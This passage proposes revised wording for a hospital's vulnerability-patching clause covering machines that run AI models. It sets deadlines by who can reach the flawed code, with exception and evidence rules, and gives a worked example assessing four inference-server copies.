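Clause 6.1.6(b) of the Sichuan standard requires operators to patch algorithm flaws promptly. In its own rules and provider contracts, the hospital could replace this clause with the version below. The suggested deadlines match those the hospital chose when it ranked its three flaws.

1. **Scope.** This clause covers every disclosed vulnerability in the software, drivers and firmware of any machine that stores, loads or runs a model. It includes hypervisors, management controllers, backup sites and test machines.
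2. **Deadline.** The time starts when the developer or manufacturer publishes an advisory. It ends when every affected copy in use runs a version without the flaw. If attacks begin later, the shorter deadline starts on the day someone reports them publicly.
3. **Exceptions.** The person responsible for a machine may ask for more time before the deadline passes. The request must name the flaw, the machines, the reason and a compensating measure that someone has tested. The head of security decides, and approval lasts no more than 14 days. One renewal is possible. After that, the hospital disconnects the machine, unless no patch exists and the measure still passes its test.
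4. **Evidence.** The hospital keeps the time of the advisory, the version reported by each running copy, and every approved exception. For flaws that strangers can reach, it also keeps the results of the same attack on isolated copies with and without the patch.

| Who can reach the flawed code | No known attacks | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers on the internet | 3 days | 1 day |
| Only people with accounts, or programs they bring in | 14 days | 3 days |
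| Nobody, under the current settings | 90 days | 14 days |

Suppose the developers of an inference server publish an advisory at 9:00 on a Monday about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting through malicious videos. A hospital has four copies of the server. An assessor who reads the records a month later can judge each copy.

| Copy | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main chatbot server | The fixed version was running by 18:00 on Monday | Pass |
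| Second chatbot server | Staff installed the patch on Monday but didn't restart the program until Wednesday | Fail, because the deadline was 9:00 on Tuesday |
| Public server for a partner clinic | The head of security approved an exception on Monday afternoon, after staff had switched video off and tested the change, and the patch followed a week later | Pass |
| Researchers' internal server | The fixed version was running by Wednesday evening | Pass, because only people with accounts could reach it and the deadline was 9:00 on Thursday |

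Under the original wording, the hospital could have described all four as prompt. The useful result is the second server, which an installation record would have listed as patched on Monday even though it remained open to attack for two days.

The new clause still depends on someone's judgement about who can reach the code. If the researchers' server was open to the internet, it missed its Tuesday deadline. The assessor should try to connect to the server from outside before accepting the longer deadline.
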